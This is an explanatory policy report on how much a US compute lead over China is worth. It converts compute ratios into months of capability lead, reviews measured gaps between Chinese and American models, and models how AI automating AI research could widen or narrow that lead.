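# How the value of an AI compute lead depends on takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

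## What a compute lead is and why governments and laboratories want one

A compute lead is an advantage over a rival in the processing power available for training and running artificial intelligence. Analysts usually state it as a ratio, so a country with five times its rival's AI computing power has a five-to-one lead. Since 2022 the United States has tried to widen its lead over China by restricting the chips and chip-making machines that Chinese firms can buy, and some AI companies, most prominently Anthropic, have urged it to go further. The value of such a lead depends on how quickly AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research themselves, and on whether a country that is ahead at that point could turn its advantage into lasting dominance. People who argue about chips often leave their assumptions about both unstated.

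### Chips, models and the frontier

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI systems. Companies link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in large data centres. A count of chips gives only a rough idea of a country's compute, because newer chips do far more work than older ones. National totals can also mislead because they don't show how many chips are in one place. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for at least one Chinese laboratory to train a model as good as the best American ones, even if its national total is smaller.

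Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model. Developers have found that more training compute improves results fairly predictably, a pattern they call scaling laws. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a made-up example: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He explained that better algorithms shift the whole curve. A method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Researchers use the term effective compute for compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory with half its rival's chips but algorithms twice as efficient has the same effective compute.

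Running a finished model, called inference, also takes chips. Amodei expects that the machines used to train a very capable model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If he is right, a country with more compute can have better models and run more copies of them.

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given moment. A capability lead is the number of months since the leader first reached the rival's current level. Amodei was estimating a capability lead when he judged, in the same essay, that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models seven to ten months older. Catch-up time is how long the rival would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing. A rival that can copy published methods may close a ten-month gap in three months, while one with too few chips may need years.

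Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. American controls cover the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the government has revised them repeatedly. The first rules, in 2022, allowed Nvidia to sell its H800 chip in China, but an October 2023 update banned those sales. The rules have since loosened. Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* described changes that let Nvidia sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X in China, followed by plans for a 25% tariff on AI chip exports. The controls also have a large gap, because they restrict the sale of chips but not their remote use. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026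 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

The official American case for a large lead dates from a speech on 16 September 2022, a few weeks before the first broad controls on chips for China. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022), who then held that post under President Biden, said that the United States had followed a "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He said this approach no longer suited the times, and that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as keep technology out of its hands. As proof, he cited the sanctions on Russia, which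 he said had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers.

Sullivan gave broad reasons, calling computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" for the rest of the economy and listing artificial intelligence beside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He did not forecast machines that match or surpass people, so his doctrine can appeal to someone who expects AI to develop slowly. It also does not specify how much a given increase in the lead is worth, which matters when controls reduce American firms' sales and provoke China to build its own industry.

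Both the old doctrine and the new one set frontier-relative goals, meaning that success depends on how far the rival is behind the best technology. A government could instead set a fixed-capability goal and try to keep a rival below a specific level, such as AI that can design biological weapons, regardless of where the frontier is. A country can meet either goal while failing the other. For example, a rival that stays two years behind a fast-moving frontier will still pass the specified level two years after the leader does.

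### Takeoff and decisive advantage

Most of those who now want the largest possible lead are thinking of a more dramatic possibility than the one Sullivan described. The mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

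Good's argument implies that AI would keep improving, but not how quickly. Each round of improvement might take a week, or each might be so much harder than the last that progress becomes very slow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, AI much better than people at nearly all cognitive work. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Recent arguments about chips mostly concern the middle of that range. In this report, "fast" means about a year or less and "gradual" means many years, so many takeoffs described here as fast would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

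Bostrom also popularised the term decisive strategic advantage, which means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

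He argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will finish it before any other has started. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and both sides advance steadily at the same pace. If takeoff lasts six months, the leader has superintelligence when its rival reaches human-level AI. If takeoff lasts ten years, the same lead puts the leader only a twentieth of the way through by then, and the two will have broadly similar systems for the next nine and a half years.

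### Four claims

The case for a compute lead runs from chips to power through four claims:

1. More chips give better models.
2. Better models help build still better ones.
3. A lead in models becomes a lead in power.
4. The leader can keep the lead, or put it to use before it runs out.

The later sections test each of these claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. If only the second is false, a compute lead still brings better models and some power, roughly as a lead in steel or machine tools once did. If the second is true, a modest advantage in chips could grow into a disproportionately large one. The two halves of the fourth claim are in tension, because a country that slows down to use its lead for something, such as safety testing, has less of it left.

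Supporters of a compute lead agree most about the first claim, but even there they differ on how much chips matter. Anthropic makes the strongest version of it. The company writes that talent, data and algorithms all matter, but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", and that laboratories need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* brought these arguments to a wide audience, put less weight on chips. He thought China could make good enough AI chips with an older manufacturing process and would build power stations faster than the United States. He credited algorithms with at least half of AI progress, so he worried most about spies stealing them. His forecast about Chinese chips looks doubtful so far. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026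 output at 4% of Nvidia's in total processing power.

Anthropic's position has to explain why Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite a wide gap in chips. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, the overseas data centres, and distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. If that is right, stricter enforcement would lengthen the capability lead. A sceptic can take the same record as evidence that extra chips add little capability, or that spillover (methods and model outputs reaching a rival) is too strong to stop. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully.

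Sullivan did not address the second claim, but Amodei has grown more confident in it. In early 2025 Amodei wrote of "the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems help make smarter ones. By January 2026 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company was perhaps one to two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself. He warned that whoever gets there first could have a "runaway advantage". Aschenbrenner had already based his forecast on an intelligence explosion.

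They differ in degree on the third claim. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence to bring complete military dominance, even over a nuclear-armed state. Amodei comes close to this in his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He is less sure than Aschenbrenner about nuclear weapons. He writes that they might still deter a country with powerful AI, but that the stakes are too high to rely on it. Anthropic is the most guarded of the three, and concedes in its paper that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces.

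### What supporters would do with a lead

Amodei has the most developed answer to the fourth claim. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. He thought even a temporary advantage might be enough. The coalition would use it to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to any country that backed its aims. He likened this bargain to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition. If all went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union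 fell.

The mid-2026 version adds terms of membership. Members would share chips freely among themselves, defend one another, coordinate safety rules and renounce AI-powered repression at home, while keeping authority over their own affairs. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

The plan works only if the adversary concludes that it cannot win, believes the offer, and does not attack while it falls behind. Aschenbrenner, who also wants to offer China a deal once American victory is clear, acknowledges the risk of attack and mentions "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects. Some who favour the controls dislike the adversarial stance that comes with them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about chips but doubted that an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes.

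Amodei responds to the charge of stoking a race by arguing that an even race is the dangerous kind. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if the two countries are evenly matched at every stage, it is rational for both to keep pushing and nothing holds either back. A clear lead, he argues, gives democracies a "buffer" that they can use to build AI more carefully. This part of his argument requires only a lead large enough to let them slow down, not world dominance.

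Anthropic's May 2026 paper illustrates these hopes with two scenarios for 2028, without assigning probabilities to them. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the gap still growing. Democracies use the lead to fix vulnerabilities in their software before Chinese hackers can exploit them, to set international norms, and to bargain with Beijing from a position of strength. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing more than makes up for that gap by deploying its models quickly at home and selling cheap AI services abroad. To reach the first scenario, Anthropic asks for stronger enforcement against smuggling and remote access, tighter limits on chip-making tools, action against distillation, and support for American AI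 exports.

The company had made the case before, in Senate testimony that Chhabra (2025) gave on its behalf in December 2025. The Biden administration's doctrine had been to maintain the largest possible lead, and Chhabra faulted it for not acting decisively or rapidly enough to do so.

### A finish line or a continuing contest

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want much the same policy but disagree about the kind of contest it is meant for. Aschenbrenner sees superintelligence as a threshold. He expects whoever has it to dominate whoever lacks it, and warns that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it can suggest "a finish line, after which one side will conclusively secure victory". The company expects an ongoing struggle over models, adoption, world markets and political stability.

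Yet Anthropic also writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. A lead that keeps compounding eventually ends in dominance, even if no one can say when, unless it is checked by continuing spillover, improvements that become ever harder to find, or a rival's ability to retaliate. Anthropic treats spillover as something policymakers should stop. The two statements could both hold if the lead, measured in months, kept growing while each month of lead conferred only modest power. But that fits badly with Anthropic's expectation that a government could field a new AI capability for cyberattack or autonomous targeting within weeks.

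Amodei's case against selling chips to China leans towards the threshold view. He wrote in January 2026 that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building powerful AI probably falls within those years. This argument works only if those years matter far more than the ones after them.

The difference affects how a government should judge a particular sale. On the threshold view, a shipment of H200s matters to the extent that China can still use the chips when the threshold is near, and American market share abroad hardly matters. On the other view, one year's sales do limited harm, which later policy can partly repair, and customers and allies matter a good deal. Harithas attributes the threshold view to unnamed "strategic planners" who, he says, believe that the first country to reach AGI (AI that matches people at nearly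 all cognitive work) will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Sullivan's public case for the controls did not depend on the threshold view.

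## How an advantage in chips becomes months of lead in capability

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet by most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap is this small partly because developers increase their effective compute so quickly that even a large advantage in compute amounts to less than a year of growth. It also depends on who uses the chips and how easily a rival can obtain methods and model outputs.

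### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor G every year, and the leader has R times as much of it as the rival. The rival is then where the leader was before its last R-fold increase. If that increase took t years, then G^t = R, which gives

t = ln R / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a five-to-one advantage and tenfold annual growth, t is 0.70 years, or 8.4 months. With hundredfold growth, the same advantage is worth 4.2 months.

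In both cases the leader has five times the rival's effective compute, so the rival is equally far behind in capability. When progress is twice as fast, that gap equals half as many months of lead, so each month represents twice as much capability.

Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, a long lead also requires a disproportionately large ratio. At tenfold annual growth, doubling the ratio adds 3.6 months, whether it goes from two to four or from 20 to 40. To double its lead in months, a country has to square its ratio, for example by raising it from five-to-one to 25-to-one.

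The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, have equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their chips to their best model. Those assumptions are only roughly true, but the formula gives a baseline to compare with the measured gap.

### How fast the frontier is moving

G is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8 times a year. Multiplying 4.2 by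 2.8 gives a G of about 12, which makes a five-to-one advantage equal to a lead of 7.8 months. Epoch's range for the doubling time is five to 14 months, which gives a lead of about six to nine and a half months.

G could be lower in future. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of all AI chips sold has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. Laboratories can increase their computing power faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely. If their computing power grew only as fast as the supply, G would fall to about seven, and a five-to-one advantage would give a lead of ten months.

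Some evidence also suggests that 12 is too low for the present. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on this scale since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. If a point always represented the same multiple of effective compute, a five-to-one advantage would now be worth a little over three months. That is a big assumption, because reasoning models also gain by using more compute each time they answer.

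A follower may progress even faster than the frontier, since it already knows what is possible. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls far faster than the usual estimate of about threefold a year, perhaps 60-fold. At that rate, a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute could repeat a result in under five months without buying more chips. The 60-fold estimate leaves out proprietary models whose training compute is poorly known, which, according to the post, probably makes it too low if anything.

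### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs records and data on Chinese production that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. That ratio of about seven to one gives the United States a lead of 9.5 months if G is 12.

Chinese factories account for little of that 10%. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, that figure reaches only 6%.

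Huawei's biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The company has been relying on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies, which Epoch expects it to use up this year. If it then has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The figures Anthropic cites, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, match the generous case in McGuire's analysis, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case is under 3% for 2026 and 1% for 2027.

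China therefore depends heavily on foreign chips, so the controls could still change the ratio a good deal. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened access to American chips. McGuire considered loosening the controls instead, and calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute that year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

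### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the months between their releases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing, which it applies by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, and uses the difference between them to calculate the model's chance of succeeding at the task.

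CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to be only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which are harder for developers to train for. An eight-month lag can also mean a large difference in performance. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

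The next leading Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was less far behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model, which came out in June, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In cyber skills the gap was four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2's cyber skills and put it four to seven months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute as saying that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

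Epoch AI's index of model capabilities found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and since January 2026 open models have been an average of four months and eight index points behind closed ones.

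At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and DeepSeek V3.2 about 145, so the capability gap has hardly changed even though the lag in months looks shorter. The formula predicts this when progress speeds up and the ratio stays the same. But the two comparisons cover somewhat different sets of models, so the match may be partly luck.

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead, which officials had put at six to 12 months, might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Cyber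 is only one field, but the result is a good reason not to treat a chatbot ranking as a measure of the whole gap.

Percentage figures make the gap look tiny. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave 2.7% in April, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These figures depend heavily on the choice of tests, because two models that both score near 100% on a test can't be far apart on it. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 42% and 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

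Release dates can also understate the American lead, since American companies sometimes hold finished models back. In a forum thread suggesting that the gap between US and Chinese models was under two months, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, two months before outsiders could use it. The commenter thought the true gap was about six months. Unreleased models matter because a laboratory can use them for its own research.

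The gap may now be widening again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese laboratories as much as nine months behind.

### Why the gap is smaller than the chips suggest

A seven-to-one compute ratio should give a lead of 9.5 months at a G of 12, and the ratio between individual companies is often larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. That should put Z.ai at least 11 months behind. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only six months behind, which corresponds to a ratio of about three and a half to one.

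National totals overstate the American advantage, partly because China's share of the world's chips excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, reportedly use American chips in Southeast Asia.

The other is that no single project has all of a country's compute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, not all of it for AI, while OpenAI had 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China's compute is also split, perhaps more so. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong contenders in China. China's domestic data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity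 of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For now, division probably hurts China at least as much as the United States, but it would put the United States at a disadvantage if China merged its projects and the United States did not.

Smuggling reduces the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Trade records support the existence of a large illegal flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute,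 removing them would raise the ratio by half, which would add two months to the American lead at a G of 12.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a laboratory benefit from a rival's training compute without having the chips. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. Epoch AI examined how much compute distillation saved when DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its own R1 model. The savings were several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and far larger on a mathematics test. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

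Epoch guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The smallest Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 84% on ordinary mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, but less than half of R1's score in science. Laboratories that distil still need to train their models by trial and error to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

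Methods also leak. Companies publish papers and hire one another's researchers, and the AI Futures Project observes that people can learn a lot about an AI just by talking to it. It also expects theft, and in its scenario China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished models. Chinese laboratories learn from one another too. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a working paper for a US congressional commission, argues that open publication lets them innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute. Epoch puts less weight on copying as a way to narrow the gap with America, because American companies can read Chinese papers too. Even a laboratory that learned a new method on the day a model was released might need a three-month training run to use it.

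The formula and the measurements are not enough to determine how much these leaks shorten the lead. If G is 12, a tenfold advantage should give a lead of 11 months, and leaks would have to be the reason Chinese laboratories are closer than that. If G is nearer 100, the lead should be six months, which is about what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, so leaks would account for little. Anthropic's claim that loopholes keep China close is therefore persuasive only if the frontier is moving at the slower rate, with G near 12.

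### What extra chips still buy

The formula leaves out some of the leader's advantages. It assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for everyone, but, as Anthropic points out, finding better algorithms takes chips too. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes on experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them and test ideas at larger scale. Some methods also save more compute in larger models, so laboratories that train the largest models benefit most.

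Laboratories with less compute could still narrow the gap. Scarcity pushes Chinese laboratories to economise, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known efficiency methods. A follower might also skip many experiments because the leader has already shown what works, and it would then spend a larger share of its research compute on final training. In Epoch's comparison, MiniMax did spend a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to show whether this pattern is general. Epoch thinks it more likely that laboratories with more compute will innovate faster, and points out that the transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

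China's many talented researchers might make up for some of its disadvantage in chips. The AI Futures Project says China could eventually have two to four times as much talent as the United States, but doubts that this would be enough, because researchers without chips can't test their ideas. It notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

A large compute ratio matters most directly for running models. The number of copies a company can run grows roughly in proportion to its chips, not their logarithm, so five times as many chips can run about five times as many copies of the same model. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the compute under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Companies can sell the work of those copies or use them for research, which may change how fast a lead grows. Sales already pay for more chips. Epoch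 estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### From three months to two years

The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both think compute is decisive and want stricter enforcement of the controls, but they expect very different leads. The AI Futures Project credited the United States with five times China's compute, yet put China only three to six months behind through 2028. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months but does not show how it arrived at that range.

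Much of the difference comes from what each expects China to do with its chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins pooling its compute in 2026 and brings 10% of the world's total into one national project. The largest American project has 15% to 20%, so its advantage is at most two to one. The table converts this ratio and the others into months of lead, assuming both sides use the same algorithms.

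| Ratio | What it compares | Lead if G = 12 | Lead if G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | Largest American project and a merged Chinese one (AI Futures Project) | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 5:1 | American and Chinese compute in 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 7.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 7.2:1 | American and Chinese compute supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 9.5 months | 5.1 months |
| 11:1 | The same countries under tighter controls (study cited by Anthropic) | 11.6 months | 6.2 months |
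| 25:1 | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 15.5 months | 8.4 months |

Getting from the AI Futures Project's estimate to Anthropic's would require China to keep its projects separate, as it has so far, and the United States to stop most smuggling and remote access. Even then, at a G of 12, an 11-to-one ratio gives a lead of just under a year. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 144 to one, well beyond even this year's gap between Nvidia and Huawei.

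Secrecy could make up the difference. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had to discover every algorithmic improvement for itself, and made each discovery only at the stage where the American leader had made it. Its algorithms would then lag along with its chips, and the formula's denominator would include only the growth in physical compute. With compute growing 4.2 times a year, an 11-to-one advantage would give a lead of 20 months, and even five to one would give 13. The controls Anthropic wants could therefore produce a lead within its range, but only if American laboratories also keep nearly all their methods and model outputs secret.

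Secrecy is difficult for companies that sell access to their models and compete for one another's staff. They can keep their best systems from most customers for a time, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security but doubts that leaks will stop by 2027 or 2028. It thinks many researchers would quit if a government moved them to a secure military base and banned their phones.

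Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research, which would make its own target harder to reach. If rivals continue to learn the resulting methods quickly, G rises and any given ratio produces a shorter lead. At a G of 100, a 12-month lead would require a ratio of 100 to one.

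## Whether AI that does AI research widens or narrows a lead

If AI speeds up AI research and a rival can quickly copy the results, a compute lead is worth fewer months. If the rival has to make each discovery itself, the lead could grow, because the leader's better models would help it find the next improvement sooner. Economists' models of research help show when each outcome would happen and how much additional chips would add.

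### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explained the feedback with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress fades. If they instead take three papers and then four and a half, the doublings take two months, six weeks and just under five weeks. If that pattern continues, software efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start.

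Although each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce. It fades if the work grows faster than the workforce.

Economists write the same idea as an equation. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do per chip, and E the number of researchers, human or AI. Software then improves at the rate

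dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage falls.

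Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A times K, where K is the amount of compute, because more chips and more efficient software both allow more AI researchers. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = k · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive essentially this equation for a fixed amount of compute. Dividing both sides by A gives software's growth rate, k · K^λ · A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, so the dividing line is r = 1.

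When r is above 1, the equation gives infinitely good software after a finite time. Real software has physical limits, and r must fall below 1 as software nears them. But the date of this "explosion" in the equation still roughly indicates when progress would be fastest.

The workforce in the equation could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. On the same assumptions, a rival with a fifth of the chips could run the equivalent of four million.

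### What five times the chips would do

Suppose that a leader has five times as many chips as its rival, and that both start with the same software, learn nothing from each other and never add chips. Compute appears in the equation only as K^λ, which multiplies the speed of progress at every level of software. The rival therefore goes through the same stages as the leader, but 5^λ times more slowly, or about 2.24 times if λ is 0.5.

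When r is above 1, the time to the explosion is 1/((λ−β)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. Since g is proportional to K^λ, the time is proportional to K^(−λ). If the leader takes 12 months, the rival takes about 27. With a β of 0.25, by the time the leader's software was approaching its physical limits, the rival's would be 11 times better than at the start.

When r is below 1, solving the equation gives

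A^(β−λ) = A₀^(β−λ) + (β−λ) · k · K^λ · t

where A₀ is the starting level and t is time. After long enough the first term on the right hardly matters, so the ratio of the leader's software to the rival's settles at (compute ratio)^(λ/(β−λ)). With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, five times the compute eventually gives software five times as good, and so 25 times the effective compute. With β at 0.75, the software ratio is 25. It becomes enormous as β gets close to λ, though it also takes much longer to get there, so the leader's advantage does not suddenly jump when r passes 1.

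Even below 1, the rival's delay in months keeps growing. After five years, the rival is where the leader was after 27 months. But progress has slowed so much by then that each month of delay represents less and less progress.

A head start in software behaves differently from a lead in chips. If both sides have the same compute, the head start shrinks until they are nearly equal when r is below 1, and grows when r is above 1.

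λ matters at least as much as r for the value of chips, though most of the debate is about r because it determines whether an explosion happens at all. The table shows how long a rival would take to reach the explosion if the leader took 12 months. The AI Futures Project expects a merged Chinese project to have roughly half the leader's chips.

| λ | Rival with half the leader's chips | Rival with a fifth of the leader's chips |
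|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 months | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 60 months |
| 1.4 | 32 months | 114 months |

The last row uses the average λ in Chan and colleagues' calculation. That average is hard to believe, because a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. The estimate also comes from counting authors on published papers, a crude measure of research effort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes an exponent of 0.5 in a model of an 18-month takeoff, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At 0.5 or below, a two-to-one advantage brings the explosion forward by five months at most.

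### A constant delay and a growing gap

A lead can also grow without getting longer in months. Suppose a rival is always exactly three months behind, perhaps because it can copy whatever the leader did three months ago. The leader's software doubles after eight months, then after another four, another two and another one, so it has doubled four times by month 15.

The rival stays three months behind the leader. During the first doubling, this delay equals three-eighths of a doubling, so the leader's software is about 30% better. By month 15, the rival has completed two doublings, as the leader had by month 12, and the leader's software is four times as good as the rival's.

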